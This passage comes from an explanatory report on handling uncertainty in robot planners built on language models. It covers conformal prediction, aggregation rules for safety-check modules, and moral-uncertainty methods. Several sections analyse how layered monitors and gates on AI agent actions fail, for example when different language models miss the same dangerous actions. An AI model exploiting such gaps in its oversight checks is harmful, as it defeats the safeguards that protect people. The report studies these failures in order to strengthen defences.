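3. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the share that should be right, and round up if necessary: (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest score is the threshold.
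4. In a new case, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.
5. If exactly one answer remains, use it. Otherwise, treat the case as undecided.

Suppose the 18th score is 0.75, so the module keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. If it gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, it keeps only "safe". If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it keeps both and has no clear verdict, even though "safe" is more than twice as likely.

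The method works because the new case is of the same kind as the other 19. If all 20 are ranked by error score, the new case is equally likely to land in any position. In 18 of the 20 positions, its score is no higher than the threshold, so the module keeps the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the module's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor module will keep more answers and leave more cases undecided.

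Stricter error targets need more examples. The formula gives a usable threshold only if the number of examples is at least (1 / error target) − 1, which is 9 for a 10% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### KnowNo: deciding when to ask for help

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) brought conformal prediction to language-model robot planners with a system called KnowNo. In their example, a person asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The planner writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The planner then chooses a letter. The team used the probabilities of single letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length.

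Conformal prediction keeps only the options above the threshold. If only "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" remains, the robot does it. If both bowls remain, it asks the person to choose. For multi-step tasks, the team scored each calibration run by its least certain correct step, so that the guarantee covered the whole run. They used 400 calibration cases. Labeling took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks.

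On a real robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85% correct plans, they compared KnowNo with a method that took the planner's probabilities at face value and with a robot that never asked:

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Probabilities at face value | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target and needed less help than the alternative, but it asked for help in two thirds of cases. When a robot arm sorted toy food by a person's partly unknown preferences, 76% of KnowNo's plans were correct, against a target of 75%, and it asked for help at least once in 92% of runs. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so it would probably ask fewer questions in an ordinary household. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, KnowNo still met the 85%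 target but asked for help in 86% of cases.

The team also tried prompting the planner to answer "certain" or "uncertain". This sometimes did well in simulation, but it gave no control over the error rate. In another alternative, the team varied the prompt 20 times and counted how often each option came up. In some scenes the right option never appeared, so no threshold could have recovered it.

### What the guarantee covers

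KnowNo's guarantee does not cover failed grasps, so the kitchen robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes every relevant object correctly and that the person the robot asks gives the right answer. If nobody is available, the robot cannot resolve undecided cases by asking.

A more serious problem for safety is that the guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 5% of proposed plans are dangerous and a module confidently labels every plan "safe". It is right 95% of the time, so it meets a 10% error target while missing every dangerous plan. A developer could calibrate on dangerous plans alone, and the target would then limit the share of them that the module misses. But a 1% target would require at least 99 labelled dangerous plans, and these would have to resemble the dangers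 the robot will meet.

The guarantee also lapses when the setting changes. Cases from an office kitchen do not justify a threshold for a home with toddlers, and the method does not detect that the new cases are different. Ren and colleagues imagine a robot collecting its calibration cases with its user at home, which would help until the household changed.

Conformal prediction covers only the question that people labelled, which in KnowNo was which next step the person wanted. The answer can take safety into account, as with the metal bowl, but whether an action will hurt someone is a different question, and researchers have seldom calibrated a robot planner on it. A single uncertainty score also combines different reasons for doubt. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) therefore separates ambiguity, hallucination and semantic conflict. This helps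 because asking the person can resolve an ambiguous instruction, but when an object may not exist, it is better for the robot to look again.

### Whether language models weigh stated doubt correctly

KnowLoop and KnowNo use ordinary software to compare a figure with a threshold. The 2022 suggestion leaves that judgment to the planner, which would receive a line such as "the detector is 70% sure that the can is in the gripper". If the figure is well calibrated and the planner has no other information, the planner should assume a 70% chance that the can is there. If the detector is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question, its report should not change the planner's estimate.

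Several studies from 2026 found that language models respond far too little to a source's stated accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave two small models multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. Raising that accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by about 360. On average, the odds rose about 4.3-fold in one model and 1.5-fold in the other. Both models moved towards the hint even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

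Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested something closer to a robot's feedback loop. Six models answered questions with a search tool that returned false answers, and the prompt told them to take the reliability labels into account:

| Label on the search result | False answers adopted |
|---|---|
| No label | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 71.5% |
| 0.50 | 71.8% |
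| 0.95 | 73.7% |
| "Low" | 70.3% |
| "High" | 74.9% |

The models were almost as persuaded by a result labelled 10% reliable as by one labelled 95% reliable. How the information arrived could matter more. When an arithmetic program returned wrong numbers, the models adopted 40.2% of them if they came from a tool call, but only 1.8% if the user supplied the same output. This is a concern for current robot planners, many of which receive their feedback as tool-call results.

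In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), a small model classified articles with the help of a prediction tool. It gave the same label as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, even though the tool's label came with a confidence figure. The model could also request a separate score for flagging likely errors, but in 83% of cases it made a single call and never requested the score.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. In its experiments, models estimated an average from a few sample numbers and a written statement about where the average lay. The prompt gave the statement a 10% chance of being wrong and explained how the average would have arisen in that case. For a predictor that follows the laws of probability exactly, the statement was worth as much as 5.0 extra samples. With reasoning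 switched on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the same benefit, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, the statement helped GPT-6 Sol and Opus only about as much as one extra sample would.

Strong models can therefore do the calculation when they reason first, so language models do not always ignore stated doubt. Reasoning is not enough by itself, since the small models in Guo and colleagues' experiment also reasoned before answering. In the number task, the model only had to estimate the average, and the prompt supplied everything needed for the calculation. A robot planner's situation is more like the search experiment, because it has to pick out the figure among many other reports while working on a task.

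The module's wording also affects how a planner interprets its reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability and found that they generally assigned higher probabilities than people do. A planner might therefore take "probably picked up the can" as stronger evidence than the developer intended. Jhang introduced the same piece of information with either "here is something else you learned" or "someone said that". The second wording weakened the models' response in 13 of 15 set-ups. Giving hearsay somewhat less weight is reasonable, but in many set-ups the models also moved in the wrong direction more often.

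A percentage also leaves out how much evidence is behind it, since "70% reliable" may rest on ten tests or a thousand. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, followed by new tosses. The models should have weighted the old results as 64 tosses, but the actual weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The weight came close to 64 when the model first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step.

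None of these studies used a robot, and there appears to be no published test of whether a robot planner gives a sentence such as "the detector is 70% sure" the right weight. *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (2024) has a design close to such a test. A language model helps a simulated robot find an object and receives answers about the scene with uncertainty labels, but it is told to leave out anything marked as uncertain, so it never has to weigh a doubtful report. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) gave simulated household robots outdated information about where things were. The best planner's score, which combines completed work with efficiency, fell from 0.71 to 0.52. This shows that wrong information harms performance, but the planner received no figure for how far to trust that information.

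Training might close the gap. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains language models to attach accurate probabilities to their answers and guides the receiving model on how much weight to give each one. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) does much the same with confidence scores from 0 to 10. Until someone shows that this works for robot planners, it is safer for ordinary software to compare a module's confidence with a tested threshold and give the planner only the result.

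## Combining uncertain reports about the facts

A robot may have several checking modules that sometimes disagree. One may object to carrying a knife past the sink while two others approve the plan. An aggregation rule combines their verdicts into one decision. Huang and colleagues called for better aggregation rules in 2022, and statistics offers several for questions of fact, such as whether anyone is within reach of the knife. How well a rule works depends on how often each module is wrong and how often the modules are wrong together. Developers can measure each module's error rate by testing it alone, but they need to test the modules on the same cases to measure how often they are wrong together.

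### Veto and majority vote

Suppose three modules check every plan, and each is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. It objects to 10% of harmless plans and passes 10% of dangerous ones. Under a veto rule, one objection blocks the plan. Under majority vote, it takes two. If the modules err independently, the error rates are:

- Veto, harmless plans blocked: 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%
- Veto, dangerous plans missed: 0.1³ = 0.1%
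- Majority, errors in either direction: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| Rule | Harmless plans blocked | Dangerous plans missed |
|---|---|---|
| One module alone | 10% | 10% |
| Veto, independent errors | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Majority, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Either rule, errors always coincide | 10% | 10% |

Whether a veto or a majority vote is better depends on how much harm a missed dangerous plan could do. If 50 of every 1,000 plans are dangerous, a veto blocks about 257 harmless plans and misses almost no dangerous ones, while a majority vote blocks about 27 harmless plans and misses 1.4 dangerous ones. The veto blocks about 171 more harmless plans for each extra dangerous plan it stops. That may be acceptable for a robot carrying boiling water near a toddler, but not for one putting away laundry.

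If the modules check every step, the veto also makes long tasks almost impossible. A harmless 20-step plan would pass 0.2% of the time under the veto and 57% under majority vote.

The last row of the table describes three modules that always make the same mistakes. Together they are no more useful than one module, whichever rule the developer picks. Real modules fall between this case and full independence.

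### Updating the odds of danger

A vote ignores how common dangerous plans are and treats a reliable module like an unreliable one. Bayesian updating takes both into account. It starts from the odds that a plan is dangerous and multiplies them for each alarm:

new odds = old odds × (share of dangerous plans that set off the alarm ÷ share of harmless plans that do)

For the modules above, the multiplier is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. If 5% of plans are dangerous, the starting odds are 1 to 19.

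| Independent alarms | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any verdict) | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 2 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 3 | 729 to 19 | 97.5% |

An all-clear divides the odds of danger by 9. One alarm and two all-clears therefore give odds of 1 to 171, or a 0.6% chance of danger. The figure of 171 harmless plans comes from these odds. A veto blocks this plan, while a majority vote passes it. Modules can also have different multipliers. One that flags 99% of dangerous plans and 1% of harmless ones has a multiplier of 99, enough to outweigh two all-clears from the less accurate modules.

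The multiplication is correct only if each verdict adds new information. Suppose two of the three modules read the same camera image, and the second adds nothing to the first. A shadow that looks like a child will then set off both alarms. If all three modules raise an alarm, they count as only two, and the probability of danger is 81% instead of 97.5%.

A robot would probably stop at either figure, so wrongly treating the modules as independent matters more when all three pass a plan. The remaining chance of danger would be about 0.007% if the modules were independent, but about 0.065%, or nine times as high, if two of them share an image.

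Verdicts may also overlap only partly. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) derive a correction for K scores that follow bell curves and share the same pairwise correlation ρ. The logarithm of the combined odds multiplier must be divided by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, which equals 2 for three scores with a correlation of 0.5. Three alarms would then count as one and a half, raising the odds 27-fold and the probability of danger to 59%.

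### Dempster-Shafer combination

Bayesian updating requires the probability of each verdict under every possibility, and a developer may not have those figures. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a module leave some of its belief uncommitted. Each module divides a total belief of 1 among sets of possibilities. It might assign 0.7 to "burn", 0.1 to "no hazard" and 0.2 to "either of these". A module whose camera is covered can assign the full 1 to the set of all possibilities, so that its report does not affect the combined result.

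Dempster's rule combines two modules as follows:

1. Take every pair of sets, one from each module, and multiply the two amounts of belief.
2. Give the product to whatever possibilities the two sets have in common.
3. If they have none in common, the modules contradict each other, so discard the product.
4. Scale up what is left until it adds up to 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a case where this goes badly wrong, using two doctors with conflicting diagnoses. For a robot carrying a pot of boiling water across a wet floor, module A might put 0.99 on "burn" and 0.01 on "no hazard", while module B puts 0.99 on "fall" and 0.01 on "no hazard". If the software treats the three outcomes as mutually exclusive, the products are:

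| | B: fall (0.99) | B: no hazard (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| A: burn (0.99) | 0.9801, discarded | 0.0099, discarded |
| A: no hazard (0.01) | 0.0099, discarded | 0.0001, no hazard |

Only 0.0001 of the combined weight remains, and rescaling raises it to 1. The combined result is therefore certainty that there is no hazard, even though each module was 99% sure there was one.

Multiplying ordinary probabilities from the same reports gives the same answer, so Dempster's rule is not the only cause. The fault is in the set-up, which requires each module to treat the other's hazard as impossible, although the robot could easily cause both a burn and a fall.

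The solution is to allow four outcomes: burn only, fall only, both, and neither. Module A now reports only on burns and module B only on falls, so "burn" covers "burn only" and "both". Their reports no longer contradict each other, so the rule discards nothing. It assigns 98.01% to both hazards, 0.99% to each hazard alone and 0.01% to neither.

When outcomes really are exclusive, as when a bottle can't hold both only bleach and only juice, a developer can have each module leave some belief uncommitted to allow for its own errors. If both modules in the example held back 10%, the original three outcomes would get about 47% for burn, 47% for fall and 1% for no hazard, with 5% uncommitted. When the rule discards 99.99% of the belief, the software should report a conflict instead of a confident answer.

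### PACT: counting observations instead of verdicts

All these rules work on verdicts and numbers alone, which do not show whether two modules read one picture or two. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration*, prove the simple but important point that no rule restricted to such numbers can tell these cases apart. Their system, PACT, which they tested on robots handing objects to people, therefore also uses provenance, the record of which observation each verdict came from. It works as follows:

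1. Software converts each module's output into amounts of support for the possible actions, such as a normal handover, a slower one, waiting for confirmation or backing away.
2. It puts outputs that share an observation into one group.
3. For each action, it keeps only the smallest support that any member of the group gives.
4. It adds up these amounts across groups.
5. The robot may act if the best-supported action also passes further checks, for instance that the person's command has not changed.

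Suppose a model reads the picture from camera 1 twice, with two different prompts, and the picture from camera 2 once:

| | Support for handing over | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1, first prompt | 4 | 1 |
| Camera 1, second prompt | 3 | 2 |
| Camera 1, smallest values | 3 | 1 |
| Camera 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PACT total | 5 | 2 |
| Total if every output counts | 9 | 4 |

If the developer ran each camera 1 prompt eight times and got the same answers, the plain totals would grow to 58 and 25, while PACT's would stay at 5 and 2.

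Jin and colleagues chose the smallest value so that another reading of the same picture never adds support. They prove that no other rule that does this keeps more of the evidence. Keeping the largest value would also ignore exact copies, but a slightly different second reading could raise the total.

Keeping the smallest value in each group is cautious when the reports support acting, but not when they are warnings. If one prompt gives strong support for waiting because a child is nearby, but the other misses the child and gives none, the group's support for waiting is zero. A second camera with a poor view could then lead the robot to choose the handover. A developer who used PACT's grouping for warnings would do better to keep the largest value in each group.

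#### What PACT assumes

PACT assumes that all modules measure support on the same scale, that adding support across groups is valid, and that the provenance records are correct. However, separate groups may not be independent. For example, two cameras may both miss a child behind the same cupboard door, and PACT would add their support for going ahead.

Some errors in the records do more harm than others. When Jin and colleagues corrupted the grouping at a rate of 50% in a simulated benchmark, wrongly splitting groups led to wrong actions in 4.92% of all cases, and wrongly merging them did so in 1.06%. Ignoring provenance altogether led to wrong actions in 8.75%. Merging is therefore the safer mistake when a developer is unsure whether two verdicts share a source, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, where six sets of measurements described each digit, merging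 all six lowered one model's accuracy by 62.6 percentage points.

#### Offline tests

The simulated benchmark covers 48 handover scenes and 31,200 cases. In 2,400 of these cases, the team made all three sources agree confidently on the wrong action. PACT withheld the action every time, because its final check required three separate groups of sources and a shared observation between two of the sources left only two groups. This shows little about whether PACT can tell wrong actions from correct ones, since the check would also have withheld a correct action that the same three sources backed as strongly.

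The other 28,800 cases are a fairer test, and in them grouping by provenance cut the average error rate among the actions PACT let through from 12.5% to 6.9%. The benefit depended on using total support to decide which actions to let through. When the team instead ranked actions by combined probability, before the final checks, PACT was the worst of six methods.

Another test used recordings of real robots, with five cameras and four prompts per picture. For each of two models, the team used PACT to make 720 decisions, from 60 episodes, about whether to go ahead. Duplicating every output up to eight times changed none of the decisions. This result follows from the arithmetic, so it confirms that the software works as designed but doesn't show that its decisions are good.

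PACT did not make clearly better decisions than counting every output separately. With the larger model, PACT approved 47 of the 57 proposed actions that matched the recording, while separate counting approved 48. Neither approved any that did not match. With the smaller model, PACT approved 43 of 53 matching actions and separate counting approved 42. Requiring the right target and the right moment made a much larger difference. Using the smaller model's verdicts alone, the system wrongly approved 91 actions, and these requirements reduced that to 1. No robot acted on any of these decisions.

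### Whether combining evidence improves the verdict

Larger tests of aggregation rules come from outside robotics, and their results are mixed. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study from the legal AI company JudicialMind, used such rules to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Two language models scored each case as a whole and paragraph by paragraph. A pipeline then combined the paragraph scores using several rules, including Bayesian updating and Dempster-Shafer.

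The pipeline ranked cases no better than the models alone. The chance that a randomly chosen violation scored above a randomly chosen non-violation was 0.83 for Claude Opus 4.8 alone and 0.82 after fusion. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.85 to 0.78. Fusion also made the probabilities much less accurate. Opus's calibration error rose from about 0.16 to 0.46, while a plain average of its paragraph scores left the error at 0.16.

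The damage came from a mismatched base rate. Violations made up 90% of the training cases but only half of the test cases, and the formula treated any paragraph that scored below 0.90 as evidence against a violation. In one case where the court had found a violation, Opus scored nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, averaging 0.79, but Bayesian updating combined these scores into a 12% chance of a violation. The problem was more in how Bayes' rule was applied than in the rule itself, but a robot developer could easily make the same mistake by tuning a module on a test set full of dangerous plans.

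Dempster-Shafer did worst in a test on 1,000 cases that used scores from a simple word-counting model. Its ranking score was 0.54, where chance is 0.50, and about three quarters of the definite verdicts it produced were wrong. Cases averaged 20 to 25 paragraphs, and combining so much overlapping evidence pushed its confidence close to certainty. A robot with three modules would have less of this problem, unless it kept combining their reports throughout a long task.

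Saka argues that fusion is still useful for deciding which cases to send to a person. With Dempster-Shafer removed, the share of Opus's errors that went to review rose from 68% to 87%. But the pipeline also sent far more cases to review, and based on the published rates, about 22% of the cases it decided alone were wrong, compared with 14% for Opus without fusion.

Bayesian fusion did help Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate whether an AI agent had completed its task. They combined the language model's own uncertainty with simple checks, such as whether a tool call had run or had changed anything. The important difference from the legal study, which took its scores at face value, is that they learned from past runs how often each signal came before a success and how often before a failure.

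Fusion raised the ranking score, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, from 0.32 to 0.44 on one set of research questions and from 0.02 to 0.21 on a set of software tasks. Across 15 environments, including simulated household tasks, the most elaborate version averaged 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the best existing method, a standard statistical model with the same kinds of input. Adding checks that carried little information worsened the result on one benchmark.

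The learned figures did not work for very different tasks. When the team moved the method between household and software tasks, its ranking was close to random. It needed 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new setting before it did better than the model's raw uncertainty. As with conformal prediction, a robot maker would need labelled cases from the kind of home where the robot will work.

Aggregation can also go wrong when many vague verdicts outweigh one clear one. Suppose one module gives a 90% chance of danger and ten uncertain ones give 45% each. A majority vote passes the plan ten to one, and the average is 49%. *Count Evidence, Not Sentences* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of each verdict as it approaches an even split, so the ten vague verdicts together count for about 1% as much as the clear one. When language models classified opinions in social media posts sentence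 by sentence, this method was on average 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best simpler one. It would be risky with an overconfident module, since it gives the most weight to the most confident verdict.

A language model can also do the combining. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a "fuser" model the verdicts and written reasons of several judges, which had picked the better of two answers in 350 difficult pairs. The fuser then made the final choice:

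| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% |
| Best weighted vote | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-235B as fuser | 86.3% |
| GPT-4.1 as fuser | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as fuser | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o as fuser | 49.7% |

Written reasons evidently contain information that a vote discards. A fuser can detect that two objections rest on the same misreading, or that the lone objector is the only one to mention the child. The best fuser overruled the majority correctly 34 times and wrongly 12 times. GPT-4o overruled it correctly 6 times and wrongly 112 times, which left it no better than a coin toss. Seven of the 12 fusers did worse than a simple vote, so a developer would have to test the fuser as carefully as the modules it replaces. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

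### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models could be wrong about the same plans even if each works from its own camera image. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Better models may therefore make each module more reliable but make the modules less useful as checks on one another.

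If two modules give yes-or-no verdicts and both are wrong about a case, they always give the same answer. The important quantity is how often this happens, and two studies from 2026 measured it directly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

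effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases. The full panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

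These sentence pairs are a hard case because people often disagree about them too. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. Whether a stove is hot has a clearer answer, so modules that check such facts may share fewer errors. Still, the result shows that using models from different companies does not make their errors independent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the closest test to a robot's gate. It examined checks on actions that an AI agent proposes to take on a computer, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. Four language models judged each action, as did a program that used 174 fixed rules to look for dangerous patterns in the text.

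| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of these two language models missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. The fixed rules had a slightly higher miss rate than either model, but pairing a model with the rules worked better than pairing it with the other model, because the rules missed different actions. Yang also tested adding another check to panels of three language models. Across four such panels, a fourth language model caught 22 actions that the panels had missed, and the fixed rules caught 86.

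Improving one check did not always improve the whole system. An extra set of rules reduced the rule program's misses by 20%, but it stopped nothing that the panels of three models had let through. Developers who test modules separately would not notice this.

Fixed rules are weak outside the area they cover. The program missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set of cloud-computing actions that few of the rules addressed. The study also didn't test an attacker who adapted to the checks. It found no link between the rules' errors and the models' errors, but it had too few cases where both missed a dangerous action to prove that the errors were independent.

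One model in Yang's study often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if someone is there to review the action, but 9.8% if the robot is unattended and the action goes ahead.

Models' names are an imperfect guide to which models make the same errors. Jin and colleagues tested eight models that read robot camera images, two from each of four families. Of the 105 ways to divide the eight into pairs, pairing them by family ranked seventh at matching the errors they shared. It is safer to run all the modules on the same dangerous cases and count how often they fail together.

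### Layered safeguards and the Swiss cheese picture

Safety engineers often compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses this comparison and recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" of defence. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* applies it to robots, with one slice each for semantic, physical and operational safety.

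Using several safeguards is reassuring because, if they are independent, they rarely all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safeguard fails 1% of the time, while a set of independent ones fails together once in ten billion cases. At 1% each, that takes five safeguards. But suppose that once the first has failed, each of the others has a 50% chance of failing too, which is about what Yang measured for two language models. All five would then fail together once in 1,600 cases, which is 16 times less often than one safeguard alone but millions of times more often than if they were independent.

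*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety science has moved beyond the Swiss cheese model because the model treats failures as random. In a robot, modules often fail together because they share a cause. Poor light affects every module that uses the camera, and an object missing from a shared list misleads every module that reads the list. Similarly, three language models that comment on the same description of a kitchen are closer to one strong check than to three independent ones.

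Safety layers that work in different ways should do better than a panel of similar models. A force limit in the robot's arm needs neither the camera nor a language model, so it has no obvious reason to fail when they do. Google DeepMind's semantic and physical layers differ in this way, which makes its stack more convincing than such a panel. However, physical limits do not cover dangers that depend on what an object is, such as bleach in a drinking glass. The semantic check may be the only layer that can catch these dangers, in which case the whole stack misses them as often as that check does.

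## Combining ethical verdicts that rest on different principles

A care-home resident falls in her room, gets up with a bruise, and asks the robot that found her not to tell the staff. A welfare module, which evaluates actions by how well people fare, returns "report it" because whatever caused the fall may cause another. An autonomy module, which evaluates actions by whether people control their own lives, returns "keep it secret".

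The two modules may agree on every fact, including a 30% chance of another fall this month. Bayesian updating and weighted votes are then little help, because they rely on how often each module has been right. If the resident falls again and breaks her hip, this does not prove the autonomy module wrong, because its verdict already accounted for that risk and still left the decision to her. A developer therefore has no record of errors for setting each module's weight.

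Philosophers call doubt about what is morally right moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the money would do and still not know whether she is morally obliged to give it away.

A developer can express such doubt as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each moral view. Suppose the credence is 0.55 for the welfare view and 0.45 for the autonomy view. People have to set these numbers. A language model's confidence would be a poor substitute, because Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues found in *Dropouts in Confidence* that confidence in moral dilemmas varied more between models than within moral dimensions.

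Credences alone leave out how bad a mistake would be on each view. Each module therefore also scores every action for choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it:

| Action | Welfare view (0.55) | Autonomy view (0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the fall | 10 | 0 |
| Keep it secret | 0 | 10 |

### Following one view or weighing both

Under the simplest rule, the robot follows the view with the highest credence and reports the fall. Newberry and Ord (2021) object in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the result depends on how finely people divide theories. If a developer splits the welfare view into two versions with a credence of 0.275 each, the autonomy view has the highest credence, at 0.45, and the robot keeps the secret even though both welfare versions favour reporting.

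Adding up the credences behind each action avoids this problem, but it still ignores how serious each action is under each view. The robot would make the same decision whether a report was a minor wrong or a grave betrayal on the autonomy view.

MacAskill and colleagues defend a rule that does take account of the stakes, maximising expected choiceworthiness. It multiplies each score by the credence in the view and adds up the results:

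- Report: 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 0 = 5.5
- Keep secret: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 10 = 4.5

The robot again reports the fall. But it could also try to persuade the resident to report it herself. Suppose this option scores 7 on the welfare view, because she may refuse, and 9 on the autonomy view, because the robot puts some pressure on her. Its expected choiceworthiness is 0.55 × 7 + 0.45 × 9 = 7.9, the highest of the options, although neither view ranks it first. If the robot had followed only the favourite view, it would still have reported the fall.

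### Whether the scores share a scale

A serious weakness of expected choiceworthiness is that its result can depend on the scale a module uses. If the autonomy module scored actions from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the scores would express the same judgments. But secrecy's expected score would now be 9 and reporting's still 5.5, so in a choice between those two actions the robot would keep the secret.

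Within one ethical view, scores of this kind show only the relative sizes of the gaps between actions. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change those relative sizes. It is disputed whether anything makes units comparable across views, so that a lost point of welfare can equal a lost point of autonomy. Without an answer, a developer who chooses the scale for each view also determines the combined verdict, perhaps without noticing.

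The choice of scale matters less when a good compromise is available. If the only options are reporting and secrecy, the decision changes when the developer multiplies the autonomy scores by more than 1.22. Persuasion, when it is also an option, is the best action for any multiplier between about 0.41 and 8.6.

The rule can also give an unlikely view too much influence. Suppose the developer has 1% credence in a view that scores breaking a confidence at −1,000. This view lowers the score for reporting by 10 points, more than the 5.5 that the welfare view adds. Newberry and Ord call this fanaticism. The developer could cap the scores, but the cap would determine how much such a view counts.

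### Voting with rankings or rescaled scores

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the right rule for combining moral views depends on what information those views provide. They use expected choiceworthiness where scores are comparable across views, and treat other cases more like elections in which each view gets votes in proportion to the credence assigned to it.

If the views only rank the actions, the proposed method is the Borda rule, which gives an action one point for each alternative it ranks above. When persuasion is an option, the welfare view gives 2 points to reporting, 1 to persuasion and 0 to secrecy, and the autonomy view gives them 0, 1 and 2. Weighting these points by the credence in each view gives reporting 1.1 points, persuasion 1.0 and secrecy 0.9. The robot reports the fall, because a ranking does not show that persuasion is nearly as good as secrecy on the autonomy view.

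If the views provide scores but no common unit, the proposal is variance voting. It subtracts each view's average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Every view then has the same spread before the credences apply:

| Action | Welfare, rescaled | Autonomy, rescaled | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fall | 1.03 | −1.41 | −0.06 |
| Keep it secret | −1.35 | 0.82 | −0.38 |
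| Persuade her to report it | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Persuasion ranks first, and doubling the autonomy scores would not change the table. However, the method assumes that the choice matters equally on each view. This is doubtful if, for instance, the actions are nearly equally good on the welfare view but not on the autonomy view.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its credence, and offered the idea as a metaphor. Newberry and Ord turn it into a more definite procedure. For the fall, it would work as follows:

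1. The welfare view sends 55 delegates and the autonomy view 45.
2. The delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each action's chance equal to its share of the vote.
3. They vote, and the action with the most votes wins. There is no lottery, but the belief in one gives the majority a reason to bargain.

If all the delegates voted for their favourite action, the lottery would be worth an average of 5.5 to the welfare side and 4.5 to the autonomy side. Persuasion is worth 7 to the welfare side and 9 to the autonomy side, so both gain by switching to it. Each side compares scores only on its own scale, so doubling the autonomy scores from 4.5 and 9 to 9 and 18 doesn't change the bargain.

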